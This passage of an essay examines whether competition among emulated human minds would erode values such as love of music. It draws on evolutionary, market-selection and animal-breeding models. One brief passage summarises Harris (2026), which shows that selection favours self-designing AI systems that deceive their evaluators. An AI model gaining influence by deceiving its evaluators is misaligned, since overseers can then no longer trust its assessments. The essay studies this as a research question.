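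*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* adds that the chance of the same person ranking first on two imperfectly correlated traits falls as the group grows, roughly in proportion to its size. So even if happier people worked better on average at every level of happiness, the best worker would almost certainly not be the happiest person alive.

The essay on tails also raises a more serious possibility, that the relationship reverses at the top. Great height, for example, may eventually make a player less agile. Suppose each additional standard deviation of output goes with 0.3 standard deviations more happiness up to two standard deviations of output, and with 0.1 less beyond that. The best worker would then be only about 0.2 standard deviations happier than average (0.6 − 0.44), instead of the 1.9 expected without a reversal. A study of ordinary workers could measure the first part of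 this curve accurately and miss the reversal completely, and research on whether happy workers produce more has the same limitation.

Firms would also have to identify the best workers, and any test would make mistakes. If test scores correlate at 0.5 with real output, the top scorer among 8 billion would on average be 3.2 standard deviations above the mean in output. If the test's errors are unrelated to the valued trait, that trait would also shift half as much as under a perfect test. But the errors may favour deceptive workers. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, shows that if deceiving evaluators adds to a system's success as well as real ability, selection favours both. His model concerns AI systems, but clients who choose emulated workers partly on impressions would reward charm and dishonesty in the same way.

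### Why firms barely evolve

Yudkowsky argues that firms don't evolve to any great extent, even though they compete, run short of resources, go bankrupt and sometimes spin off new firms. Much of a firm's character depends on its leading people, and a chief executive can't split in two. If a firm's great-great-grandchildren barely resemble it, selection can't build up over more than about four generations. Bankruptcy does remove bad firms, but he compares this to short-lived stars being less likely to be visible in the night sky, because the survivors don't pass on what made them last. People design most of the complex features of a successful firm, and selection adds only a little.

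DNA is copied with only about one error per hundred million letters in each generation. A gene with a 3% advantage can spread over 768 generations, and another gene that depends on it can then arise. Yudkowsky concludes that complex adaptations need many rounds of faithful copying, a lasting link between traits and reproduction, plenty of variation, and frequent replacement of much of the population.

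Emulation would let firms copy themselves faithfully, which they cannot do now. A firm that employed emulated minds could open a branch staffed by exact copies of its whole team, including the chief executive. Its habits could then last for hundreds of rounds, and the effects of selection could accumulate among firms as well as among minds.

Accurate copying can also limit selection. Yudkowsky considers tiny self-copying machines with encrypted instructions, in which any error would scramble the whole code. Such machines would hardly vary. In the Price equation, the effect of selection depends on the covariance between a trait and reproductive success, which is tiny if the trait hardly varies, even if the two are perfectly correlated. The same would apply to a population of identical minds.

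A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that important changes don't require complex adaptation. If one machine lost the switch that stops it copying itself, a single step of selection could be enough for disaster. This matters for value erosion because losing a trait is often much easier than building one. An eye requires a long series of improvements, but a population can lose its taste for music as soon as a productive clan without that taste outgrows the rest. Yudkowsky's conditions are stricter than that kind of change requires.

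### Where selection runs out

Selection among exact copies always ends at the fittest type already present. Harris derives this from the Price equation by taking fitness as the trait. If copies match their originals, the rise in average fitness each round equals the variance in fitness divided by average fitness. The biologist Ronald Fisher published the original version of this theorem in 1930.

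Suppose three clans of equal size have fitness 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02. The variance is about 0.00007, so average fitness at first rises by less than a hundredth of a percent per round. It keeps rising until the fittest clan has replaced the other two. The average is then 1.02, and selection can't raise it further because no variance is left.

Choosing the best people to scan would use up most of the variation at once. The top thousand would already average 5.3 standard deviations above the mean in output, and narrowing them down to the best person would add only 1.1. With r = −0.1, this last step would lower the valued trait by a further 0.1 standard deviations. Animal breeders can keep improving a herd because sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation, which exact copying does not do.

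As long as nobody altered minds, competition could not create a worker outside the range of people who had been scanned. That range is wide and includes people who care little for friendship or play, but nobody without consciousness.

### Where new variation would come from

Experience changes every running mind. The changes are mostly small and undirected, but copies inherit them if the firm copies the experienced mind instead of an archived version. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, describes how such changes can balance selection. Suppose minds that don't play music leave 1% more successors, but one in a thousand non-players takes up music each round and no player ever stops. Players then settle at about 10% of the population instead of disappearing. If about 1% of non-players took it up each round, non-players could not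 spread at all.

Experience can also work the other way. If one player in a thousand gave up music each round and nobody took it up, the number of players would halve in about 690 rounds, even without competition.

Firms could stop such drift. Carl Shulman suggests that members of a "superorganism", his term for a group of closely cooperating copies, could agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their values diverged. New copies would come from a saved version whose loyalties the group had thoroughly tested. This would preserve a love of music as reliably as it preserved loyalty, but the firm would lose whatever the deleted copies had learned.

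Random change may also favour sturdy minds over the most productive ones. In a model that Harris reviews, a type with a high but narrow fitness peak can lose to one with a lower, broader peak, because small random changes quickly ruin the narrow type's descendants. With ten traits, a population grows at about 61% of the peak rate if the peak is ten times as wide as a typical random change, and at about 95% if it is a hundred times as wide. Experiments with viruses have supported the prediction. An emulated specialist that a few odd experiences could make useless might do worse than an ordinary, adaptable person, though nobody knows how fragile such specialists would be.

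Training differs from other experience because an employer directs it. It can spread a skill or a work habit through a clan in one step, since only one copy has to learn it. But it works through the brain's existing ability to learn, so its effects probably stay within what the original person could have become.

Editing could go further, and it could be repeated. Suppose engineers make 1,000 variants of a mind in each cycle, and the standard deviation of the variants' output is only 0.02 times that among people today. The best variant would then beat the average by about 0.065 of today's standard deviations. After 100 cycles the gains would add up to 6.5 standard deviations, as much as choosing the best of 8 billion people. If the edits changed the valued trait by similar amounts, and those changes correlated with the changes in output at r = −0.1, the trait would fall by another 0.65 standard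 deviations. Every further 100 cycles would do the same for as long as engineers could find useful edits.

Combining modules from different minds could produce the largest jumps, because a firm could join one person's gift for mathematics to another's gift for language. It would also weaken the protection a trait gets from being positively correlated with a useful one. If a firm could copy only a cheerful person's patience, the correlation between the two traits in whole people would no longer predict what happens to cheerfulness. Editing could have the same effect.

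Harris's own model comes closest to this kind of redesign. Each system in it designs successors that may differ greatly from itself, while people decide how much computing power each system gets. Average fitness need not rise and can fall towards zero, because a system's long-run success depends on how well its descendants do. But if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of leaving a line of descendants just like itself, fitness converges on the highest value any reachable design can have.

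Emulated minds would probably meet that condition even if nobody intended it, since an owner can always copy a mind unchanged. Exact copying would preserve each improvement while redesign supplied the next, and together they could take minds much further from their human starting point than either could alone. Harris also finds that anything people value that is correlated with fitness ends up at the level that maximum fitness predicts, provided there is a limit to how bad things can get. His model leaves out communication between systems and any adjustment to rivals, so it can't show how rules or bargaining might change the result.

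### Whether anyone could prevent unwanted variants

Bostrom thought minds that value things for their own sake could be protected only by preventing rival types from arising or by changing which types succeed. He rejected the first as a complete solution because checking copies for errors would not stop enhancement, learning or exposure to new ideas from producing new types. Preventing that too might require a static society that banned personal experiments, enhancement and social reorganisation, and he thought such a society undesirable in itself.

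He argued that even that would come too late, because some people alive now would gladly give up leisure to multiply, and he saw no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. Prevention could still help in particular cases, such as a ban on building a specific type of mind that was clearly harmful and could be avoided with little sacrifice.

In a footnote, he suggests a more modest safeguard. Before accepting an enhancement, an emulated mind could appoint an unmodified copy of itself as overseer, with the power to reverse the change within a set time. This would protect minds that wanted to keep their values, but it could not restrain clans that didn't, and reversals would put cautious clans at a small disadvantage.

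Bostrom's argument shows that unwanted variants would sometimes arise, but not that they would win. A one-in-a-million type with a 1% advantage per round would still be only one in 10,000 after about 460 rounds. At one round a day, inspectors who could examine the hardware would have more than a year to find it while it was still rare. If its odds doubled each day, they would have about a week. How complete prevention must be therefore depends on the size of the worst variants' advantage.

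### The unknowns that matter most

How far selection could change emulated minds probably depends most on the supply of useful edits. A weak pressure against a valued trait could continue for thousands of cycles if useful edits kept coming, whereas competition without them could only choose among kinds of people who already exist. Nobody can yet estimate how many useful edits a human brain allows, or whether they would soon run out.

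The sign of the correlation comes next, because moving from r = 0.1 to r = −0.1 turns a gain of 0.6 standard deviations into an equal loss. A sample of about 400 people is enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.1 from zero, but it would be difficult to measure output accurately among exceptionally productive people in jobs like those emulated minds would do.

The pace of copying would affect the final result less than it would affect how much time people have to respond. Daily rounds of copying would bring about the same change as yearly rounds in one 365th of the time.

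The rapid technical change that Assadi describes could also give some protection against selection by keeping any advantage from lasting. Suppose new kinds of work appear every 100 rounds, and each time the 1% advantage goes at random to players or non-players. By the odds formula, the odds would typically change about fortyfold in one direction or the other after 1,390 rounds, compared with a millionfold if the advantage never switched. Emulated researchers might keep technology changing that quickly for a while, but the protection would end if invention slowed.

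## Models in which patient agents keep their values

The estimates of how fast selection works assume that minds act on their values all the time, so a clan that loves music makes fewer copies of itself in every round. The clan could instead work, save and copy itself as hard as any rival, and spend the proceeds on music later. Selection would then not disfavor its love of music until the spending began. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, made this argument in 2013, and economists have studied a related question about traders since the early 1990s.

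### Christiano's argument

Suppose one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of himself. Both have to survive, gather resources and defend them. Christiano reasoned that the altruist would first expand too, or join others in stopping the egoist's expansion, and spend her share on happy lives afterwards. Selection would therefore not favour selfishness over altruism.

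Christiano gave two reasons why evolution has not worked this way so far. Animals follow short-range drives instead of planning for a distant goal, so the ones that multiply are those whose drives happen to lead to offspring. People also can't pass on their goals accurately, even through institutions. A charitable foundation, for example, has to hire staff from the general population, whose values slowly pull it back towards the average. Christiano expected machine intelligences to escape both limits. Emulated minds could pass on their goals accurately from the start by copying themselves exactly, but at first they would plan no better than the people they came from.

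Without these limits, Christiano argued, selection favours patience. Investors who care more about later returns save more and end up richer. People who care what government looks like in a century will work on that while others pursue short-term wins. He concluded that the most influential people in a thousand years will be those who now care what happens then, and considered this one of the more solid predictions anyone could make about the future.

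Christiano's argument gives more reason to expect goals to survive than ways of living. He expected preferences about one's own near future to die out. A mind that wants to play the piano tonight has to give up working time to do so, whereas one that wants piano music to exist in ten thousand years can work through the night. So even if he is right, the long period of saving might look much like the drudgery Bostrom feared, although many of the workers would intend to end it.

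Christiano also thought people's wishes for the distant future are mostly altruistic. He guessed that a bargain among all of humanity's long-term wishes would be perhaps ten times worse than his own ideal, but probably not a thousand times worse. He admitted this impression came mostly from academics and intellectuals. He expected altruists to create most of the value in the world even if they held only 1% of its resources, because self-interested people have little reason to bring large, happy populations into existence.

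### Patience in a market

*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) surveys economic research on whether markets shift wealth towards people who make good decisions. In its basic model, a fixed number of traders live forever. In each period, chance picks one of several states of the world, such as a good or a bad harvest, and every trader receives some of a single consumption good. The total supply never exceeds a fixed limit. Markets are complete, which here means that for each possible state, traders can buy a security that pays out only if that state occurs.

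Traders differ in three ways. The discount factor, β, is the weight a trader gives to the next period relative to the present one. Each trader also has beliefs about how likely the states are, and a payoff function that describes how much satisfaction different amounts of consumption bring. Each trader's long-run fate depends on a single number:

survival index = log β − I

I = sum over all states of p × log(p ÷ q)

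Here p is the true probability of a state and q is the probability the trader gives it. The penalty I is zero if the trader's beliefs are exactly right and positive otherwise. If anyone else has a higher index, the trader's consumption shrinks towards zero.

A trader with correct beliefs and a logarithmic payoff function consumes a fraction 1 − β of his wealth in every period, where β is his discount factor. If one trader has a discount factor of 0.99 and another has 0.98, the patient trader consumes 1% of his wealth each period and the impatient one 2%. If they start with equal wealth, the impatient trader at first consumes twice as much. But the ratio of the patient trader's wealth to the impatient trader's grows by a factor of 0.99 ÷ 0.98 each period, and after 69 periods the patient trader consumes more. After 500 periods the ratio is about 160, and the patient trader owns 99.4% of the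 total wealth. This happens because the impatient trader keeps selling later consumption to buy earlier consumption, at prices both traders accept.

Wrong beliefs can cancel this advantage. Suppose the state depends on the toss of a fair coin:

| Discount factor | Probability the trader gives to heads | Penalty | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50% | 0 | −0.0101 |
| 0.99 | 55% | 0.0050 | −0.0151 |
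| 0.98 | 50% | 0 | −0.0202 |
| 0.99 | 60% | 0.0204 | −0.0305 |

The patient trader outlasts an accurate but impatient rival if he thinks the chance of heads is 55%, and loses to that rival if he thinks it is 60%. The two are evenly matched at about 57%.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that survival in such economies depends only on discount factors and beliefs, so a trader's payoff function, including appetite for risk, makes no difference. This result supports Christiano, because it suggests that a trader who would spend a fortune on symphonies does as well as an equally patient trader who would spend it on palaces.

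Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, studied an economy in which income comes from assets with random yields, like fruit trees. He found that among equally patient traders, only those with correct expectations survive, provided there are some. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, explain why. Each trader considers the long-run histories his rivals expect practically impossible, so he gladly sells his claims to consumption in them. The trader who expected the history that actually happens ends up with everything.

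Traders with equal patience and identical beliefs keep the same relative wealth forever. If their beliefs differ but are equally far from the truth, luck moves wealth back and forth between them, and each will repeatedly own nearly everything. In the model a trader can recover from almost nothing, but a real clan that poor might not survive long enough to do so.

### What the market model leaves out

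In the model, whatever a trader consumes is gone. Among emulated minds, a clan that wanted only more copies of itself would never have to choose between consuming and investing, because each copy it paid for would also be a worker who earned money. If a music-loving clan spent 1% of its wealth on concerts each round and otherwise did equally well, it would steadily lose ground to the copying clan, even if it were equally patient. To keep up, it would have to postpone the concerts until competition no longer mattered.

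Markets also select traders by what they do, whatever their reasons. Blume and Easley point out that a trader who follows a fixed rule for saving and investing, without maximising anything, can drive out rational traders whose wealth grows more slowly. A clan that saved out of habit would therefore do as well as one with a thousand-year plan, if both made the same investments.

Tastes matter again if the economy keeps growing. Suppose the value a trader gets from one more unit of consumption falls in proportion to c^(δ−1), where c is consumption. With δ = 0.5, four times the consumption halves the value of another unit. With δ = 0, the logarithmic case, it cuts that value to a quarter. If total supply grows at rate g, the index becomes

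survival index = log β − I + δ × g

If the economy grew by more than about 2% a period, an impatient trader with β = 0.98 and δ = 0.5 would drive out a patient one with β = 0.99 and δ = 0, because growth favours traders whose desire to consume more fades more slowly as they get richer. By the same reasoning, a clan content with a few thousand happy lives would lose ground to one that always wanted more copies, even if the contented clan cared more about the future.

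The model's conclusions can also fail if traders can't insure against every event. Blume and Easley describe a market in which over-optimistic traders bid up the price of an asset. Traders with correct beliefs see that the asset is a poor investment, so they save less and consume more. This is the best choice for them, but it eventually drives them out of the market. Sandroni found that accurate traders with logarithmic payoffs still have an advantage when markets are incomplete. Emulated minds' markets would be incomplete, since it is hard to imagine anyone selling a mind insurance against a change in its own values.

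Spending on what one values also leaves a smaller reserve for bad times. Blume and Easley report a result by Dutta and Radner that firms almost surely fail if they try to maximize the value of the dividends they pay their owners. These firms keep only a limited reserve, and a run of losses eventually exceeds it. Firms that follow other rules have some chance of lasting forever. A clan that regularly withdrew money for art or leisure would run a similar risk of failure.

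### Settling space first

Christiano's planners need a point at which they can safely stop saving. In 2012 Carl Shulman described a race to settle space that would have such a point. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to spread through an otherwise empty universe at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with large populations living rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could expand almost as fast as the Locusts until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start creating happy lives.

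The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry instructions for this later stage. A probe that can cross space and build more probes already needs an enormous store of technical and astronomical data, so Shulman supposed that the extra instructions might add a billionth to that store. Fuel, shielding and machinery weigh far more than data, so the instructions might slow the probe by only a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind the Locusts. Random differences in the distances between stars would matter much more.

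This tiny handicap would be decisive only over distances far greater than the colonists could travel. The Eudaimonians would fall a trillion light-years behind after a trillion trillion light-years, but the expansion of the universe leaves only galaxies within a few billion light-years in reach. As unclaimed stars ran out, the Eudaimonians would also gain less from burning resources for extra speed. Shulman expected error-correcting codes to protect the instructions from mutation on the way.

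Shulman's figures are rough illustrations, and they apply to values stored in a dormant file during the voyage. A crew that had to enjoy itself along the way would need far more resources. A clan of emulated minds could similarly archive its music-loving original and run stripped-down workers until the race was over. Someone would then have to restart the original, and the workers might see no reason to do so.

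Hanson's 2008 chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* models settlers near the outer edge of a wave of colonisation about a million years from now. He assumes that technology has stopped improving and everyone has the same tools. Resources lie in "oases", such as stars, with almost nothing between them. Settlers send a seed to an oasis, build up capital there and launch more seeds, most of which are lost on the way. Defending a developed oasis takes far fewer resources than conquering one.

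Colonies at the leading edge all follow nearly the same strategy because slower strategies have already dropped out. Settlers there spend little on luxuries that would delay a colony's growth or a seed's flight. Hanson's equations set the value of a new colony equal to the expected value of the colonies its seeds will later found, so a luxury such as a concert hall would add nothing to it. He still thought that such settlers could find value and happiness in their hard lives.

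Life far behind the edge could be very different from life at the edge. A colony can leave a few members at an oasis after launching its seeds, and this is such a small disadvantage that competition selects only weakly against it. Those who stay can repel later arrivals indefinitely and repopulate the empty oases nearby. Hanson called their behaviour somewhat arbitrary, since it would depend on details that nobody can predict. The race to colonise would then have little influence on behaviour in most of the settled region.

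The models are more compatible than their descriptions of the settlers suggest. Hanson's settlers have various traits and the fastest win, while Shulman's Eudaimonians deliberately copy the fastest strategy and plan to abandon it later. In Hanson's model, settlers could follow such a plan without falling far behind, because diverting a few resources at places the race has already passed barely slows the leaders. The model also suggests that without a plan, the people left behind would create happy lives only by luck. Hanson gave his assumptions at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of our descendants in that era.

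Both accounts also assume that settlers can keep what they have. Shulman thought the distances between stars would help defenders, and that settlers who feared attack could at least use up their resources quickly on computation. Emulated minds on Earth would lack the protection of distance, and a clan that stopped competing to enjoy its savings would be surrounded by clans still competing.

### Why patient planners might lose

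Christiano considered the objection that planners who keep their values might be too inefficient to compete with minds that follow simpler rules. He answered that a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it won some irreversible victory such as killing everyone else. He conceded that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence and that he had not addressed this. He thought people would probably handle the problem, but he put the chance below 90%.

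Short-sighted rivals could also decide the outcome before patient agents accumulate most of the wealth. If the patient trader with β = 0.99 began with only 1% of all wealth, he would need about 450 periods to own half. During that time the other owners could tax savings, seize them or rewrite the rules on inheritance. People who care about the distant future may also hesitate to take drastic steps because they know how little they can foresee.

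Bostrom's 2004 paper gave three reasons to doubt that minds with eudaemonic values could protect themselves by saving in a free market. First, someone might steal their savings. A 1% chance each period of losing everything would lower a saver's discount factor from 0.99 to about 0.98 (0.99 × 0.99), the same as the losing trader's. Second, the savers' own values might change before they spend, which would also give them reason to save less. Third, a clan that hoarded from habit would not save less because of either danger.

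His remaining doubt concerned free riding. Suppose a thousand clans all want joyful minds to exist in the far future, and each unit a clan saves for this purpose is worth 0.01 units to every clan. Together the clans gain ten units for each unit saved, but the clan that saves it gains only 0.01, so each would rather leave the saving to others. Free riding does not affect a clan that wants only its own copies, because nobody else will make them.

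Patient people can also have almost any goal, including a religious or political fanatic's plan for everyone else. Suppose people with kind long-term aims hold 1% of all resources, fanatics with long-term aims hold 0.2%, and the rest belongs to people who ignore the distant future and whose holdings don't grow. If the holdings of both long-term groups grow by 5% per round, the two groups end up with nearly everything, and the kind group has five-sixths of it. If the fanatics' holdings grow by 6% instead, each group has about 49% after about 170 rounds, and the kind group's share falls to 1% about 485 rounds later.

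Fanatics might grow faster because they seize power without scruple, or slower because they are bad at compromising and misjudge evidence. The survival index penalises wrong beliefs about what will happen, but not cruel aims.

### Where Christiano and Hanson part

Hanson reached a bleaker conclusion in a 2021 blog post, *On Evolved Values*. People now have a jumble of habits and desires that used to lead to many descendants. With enough further evolution, he argued, our descendants will know plainly that what they value is having more descendants, because a simple, explicit goal works better in varied and changing environments. He called this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knew, and expected it to hold for artificial minds and for teams that reproduce as a unit. Under a world government that controlled reproduction, selection would favour those who won its favour and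 so got permission to reproduce.

Christiano and Hanson agree that people who care about the distant future will shape it, and both expect short-sighted desires to lose influence. Hanson's theoretical premise is weaker than his prediction, because it requires only that evolved minds behave roughly as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted many descendants. Christiano's altruist meets this condition as long as she keeps expanding, so selection doesn't favor a mind that wants descendants for their own sake over her.

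Christiano and Hanson disagree about whether a patient agent can ever spend her share of resources on something other than growth without losing her influence. Christiano thinks she can, because by the time she spends it, her share lets her shape the future. Hanson thinks that anyone who spends on other things must accept that tendencies like theirs will decline. He applies this even to good deeds, since someone who builds a useful bridge at the expense of their own long-run reproduction leaves fewer descendants inclined to build bridges.

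Suppose a thousand clans all plan to save for 10,000 rounds and then spend everything on a festival, but one clan loses that purpose and keeps only the habit of growth. It behaves like the others until the festival begins, then starts to take over whatever they give up. If the clans have by then agreed to stop competing, or each can defend what it owns, the festival goes ahead and the odd clan just stays rich. If competition continues, the outcome Hanson predicts still happens, 10,000 rounds later. Christiano's argument therefore requires that purposes survive copying and that a time comes after which minds can spend without losing their place. Shulman's race leads to such a time, provided settlers can defend their stars.

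The only escape Hanson sees is to stop evolution or slow it to a crawl. That would take a strong government over the whole civilisation, and it would work only until the civilisation met expanding aliens. He thinks such a society would risk slow decay, and he doesn't consider the escape worthwhile. He had been less certain in 2008, when he wrote in *Biting Evolution Bullets*, a post on the same blog, that preventing a "cosmic wildfire" might justify the risk of totalitarian rule, though he was far from sure. The astronomer Milan Ćirković had suggested that selection might not apply to uploaded minds living in virtual cities, where copies are cheap and nobody has genes to pass on. Hanson replied in the same post that there can be "genes without DNA", and that selection doesn't need violence or great expense.

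In a later note to the 2021 post, Hanson acknowledged that there may be several stable outcomes, and that in some, maximising reproduction could also serve other values. He doubted that anyone could keep the right conditions in place for long. Emulated minds could at least keep their purposes fixed by restarting from saved copies, as Shulman's superorganisms would. A clan might need to do this only for the few planners who controlled its savings.

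## What selection for output did in plants and animals

Nobody can observe emulated minds competing, but breeders have selected plants and animals for output for more than a century. Their results show how far strong selection for one trait can go and what happens to traits that nobody selects for. These cases are only analogies, since maize has no values, hens can't negotiate, and neither reproduces by exact copying.

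### A century of selection in maize

In 1896 breeders in Illinois divided a single population of maize into separate lines. Every year they planted seed from the ears richest in oil in one line and from the poorest in another, and they did the same for protein. The original kernels contained 8–12% protein and 4–6% oil. After 100 yearly generations, according to *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection*, the high-protein line had reached 32% protein and the high-oil line 20% oil, while the low-protein and low-oil lines had fallen to 4% and 1%.

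Protein content in the high-protein line rose at a nearly constant rate. *The Effects of Selection* (1915) reported a rise from 10.9% to 14.83% in about seventeen years, a little over 0.2 percentage points a year. The average over the whole century was also about 0.2 points a year.

The low lines eventually stopped responding. Oil content can't fall below zero, and *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* suggests that the low-protein line has reached the minimum protein a seed needs to survive. But the lines still had genetic variation. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* describes how oil and protein rose again quickly when breeders reversed selection after 48 generations. The reversed low-protein line later reached 15% protein, more than the original population had.

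The response lasted so long because many genes affect each trait. Researchers who crossed the high-oil and low-oil lines after 70 generations found at least 50 regions of the genome that contributed to the difference, none responsible for more than 2% of it, according to *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*. No plant in 1896 had all the favourable versions of these genes, and mating kept bringing more of them together. New mutations may also have helped. They best explain why flour beetles kept getting heavier through 130 generations of selection, according to *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection*.

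Among exact copies, editing minds or joining modules from different people would have to supply the variation that mating supplied in maize. If human abilities, like oil content in maize, depend on a great many small differences, useful edits might keep coming for a long time. The maize result is weak evidence for that, since that trait is far simpler than a mind.

Selection for protein also made the protein less nutritious, which the breeders did not measure. Most of the added protein consists of zeins, which lack lysine, a nutrient that people and livestock must get from food. *Proteome balancing of the maize seed for higher nutritional value* notes that lysine makes up an even smaller share of the protein in the high-protein line than in ordinary maize.

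### Chickens bred for growth

Researchers at the University of Alberta raised a 2005 commercial breed of meat chicken alongside two strains that breeders had left unselected since 1957 and 1978. On the same feed, the 1957 birds weighed an average of 905 grams after 56 days, the 1978 birds 1,808 grams and the 2005 birds 4,202 grams.

Chickens changed this quickly partly because a hen can have about 120 offspring a year and a cock close to 1,000, so breeders can reject all but the best. A cow may have only one calf a year, and cattle have improved more slowly. Emulated minds would allow much stronger selection than chickens do, because they could be copied without limit.

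The birds' organs did not grow in proportion. At five weeks, breast muscle made up about 9% of body mass in a strain unselected since the 1950s and nearly 18% in a modern one, according to *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry*. Muscle also outgrew the heart and lungs that supply it with oxygen. *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* links this mismatch to ascites, an often fatal buildup of fluid in the abdomen. In one comparison of two strains, the one that gained more weight had more deaths from ascites. According to *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality*, however, rapid growth doesn't inevitably cause the circulation to fail.

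The usual explanation is that an animal has limited resources, and production can take so much that too little remains for coping with stress and fighting disease (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014, *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*). Bostrom's drudgery scenario similarly treats time and hardware spent on play as lost to work. But chickens' resources were not fixed. At the published rates of feed use, a 2005 bird ate about three times as much in 56 days as a 1957 bird, and weighed more than four and a half times as much. Breeders increased both the supply of resources and the share that went to muscle, so limited resources alone don't explain why the heart lagged behind.

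Broilers are also slaughtered at about five weeks old, so the farmer loses nothing if their hearts would have failed later. The emulated workers whom Hanson calls spurs would exist for a few hours, so an employer would have just as little reason to care whether their minds could stay healthy for a year.

Selecting broilers for still faster growth would gain little. Modern broilers reach 2.2 kilograms in 34 or 35 days, and *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* estimates that growth at the biological limit would save only another 1.2 days. A slower-growing breed, chosen for its welfare and slaughtered at 56 days, would need 27% more feed energy, so farmers who compete on price alone are unlikely to choose it. Regulators can change the rules for all farmers at once, as the European Union did for egg producers when it banned conventional battery cages from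 2012.

### Hens chosen by the cage

Hens kept together in cages peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers usually limit the damage by trimming beaks and dimming the lights. In 1982 the geneticist William Muir started an experiment to breed hens that could live together without this. He housed each family of hens with the same father in one cage, then kept or rejected the family as a group based on how well its cage did.

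Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, reported that annual deaths fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens caged alone, where no other hen could peck them. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. Eggs per hen, counting the hens that died, rose from 91 to 237 a year. With better survival but the old laying rate, the figure would have been about 180, so roughly three-fifths of the gain came from better survival.

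Muir did not breed a line by selecting individual hens in this experiment. The closest comparison came later, with a commercial line that breeders had continued to select mainly for each hen's output in a cage of her own. Muir and colleagues report that researchers housed hens from three lines in cages of twelve, with untrimmed beaks and full light. By 58 weeks of age, 89% of the commercial hens had died, compared with 54% of hens from an unselected line of the same stock and 20% of the group-selected hens. The commercial hens laid the most eggs in single cages, but the group-selected hens laid the most in shared cages.

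The commercial breeders produced violent hens unintentionally. They measured output in a setting where hens could not hurt each other, so their records showed no harm from violence.

### Why choosing individuals can backfire

Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, explain the difference by splitting a hen's inherited influence on output into two parts. One is her effect on her own output, and the other is her effect on each hen that shares her cage. In a cage of n hens:

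total effect = effect on herself + (n − 1) × effect on each cage-mate

Suppose that in a cage of nine hens, a bully lays 10 more eggs a year than a peaceful hen would, but each of her eight cage-mates lays 3 fewer because of her. The cage then produces 14 fewer eggs in total (10 − 24 = −14). A breeder who compares individual hens in mixed cages breeds from the bully because she lays the most. In a cage of nine bullies from one family, each hen gains 10 eggs from her own aggression and loses 24 to the others, so a breeder who compares whole cages rejects that family.

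Ellen and colleagues calculated the expected change in survival per generation for hens bred by crossing two lines:

| Breeder chooses | Cage-mates unrelated | Half-sisters | Full sisters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best individuals | −8.1 days | 0 days | +8.1 days |
| The best cages | +10.5 days | +17.5 days | +24.1 days |

Selecting individuals works better among sisters because a bully's victims tend to share her genes, so the harm she does also lowers her own family's record. Even among strangers, it doesn't always backfire. In purebred hens, where good survivors were not especially harmful to others, the same calculation predicted a gain of 9.7 days. In mink, the animals that bite more also get bitten more. The result depends on whether individuals do well at the expense of those around them.

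Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, tested the effect of relatedness directly. They used the same statistical method to select for weight at 43 days in two populations of quail, one housed in family groups of 16 and the other in random groups. Average weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection in the family-housed population and 0.13 grams in the other, and death rates were 6.6% and 8.5%. But selecting whole families increases inbreeding, which uses up genetic variation faster.

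Results on commercial farms have been less dramatic. A breeding company selected hens over six generations for the survival of their caged relatives. The selected line lived 13 and 19 days longer than the unselected line in two generations and 12 days less in another. The company had to choose parents before most of the deaths happened, which weakened selection. Crowding and lighting also affected the death rate.

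Teams of emulated minds could resemble either kind of cage. Ellen and colleagues show that if all the members of a group are clones, choosing the best individuals always moves the population in the intended direction. A firm that built each team from copies of one person could therefore pick its highest earners without breeding bullies, because a bully's victims would be its own copies. Hanson expects firms to copy mixed teams as a unit, which is like selecting whole cages. Both arrangements would favour traits that help team-mates, including honesty and willingness to share credit, but neither would protect outsiders. Caged hens can peck only their cage-mates, whereas a team could mislead its clients or sabotage a rival, and a firm that counted only the team's earnings would reward this.

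Employers already face the same problem as breeders. Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues argue in *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* (2023) that universities judge scientists by their own papers, citations and grants, and so overlook how they help or harm their colleagues. In focus groups, scientists described delaying reviews of competitors' papers and exploiting doctoral students to get ahead.

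### Breeding for temperament

Breeders can also select for temperament directly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding farmed silver foxes in Siberia, choosing the ones that reacted most calmly to people as parents. Within about ten generations, some cubs wagged their tails and sought human company. His colleagues also reported floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats, which they had not selected for. Many scientists interpreted these traits as side effects of selecting for tameness.

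In 2019 Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged this interpretation. The foxes descended from animals on Canadian fur farms, where people had bred foxes since the nineteenth century and some foxes were already friendly and had spotted coats. The unselected traits may therefore have been present in the founding foxes. The foxes still became tamer during the experiment, but they were no longer fully wild when it began.

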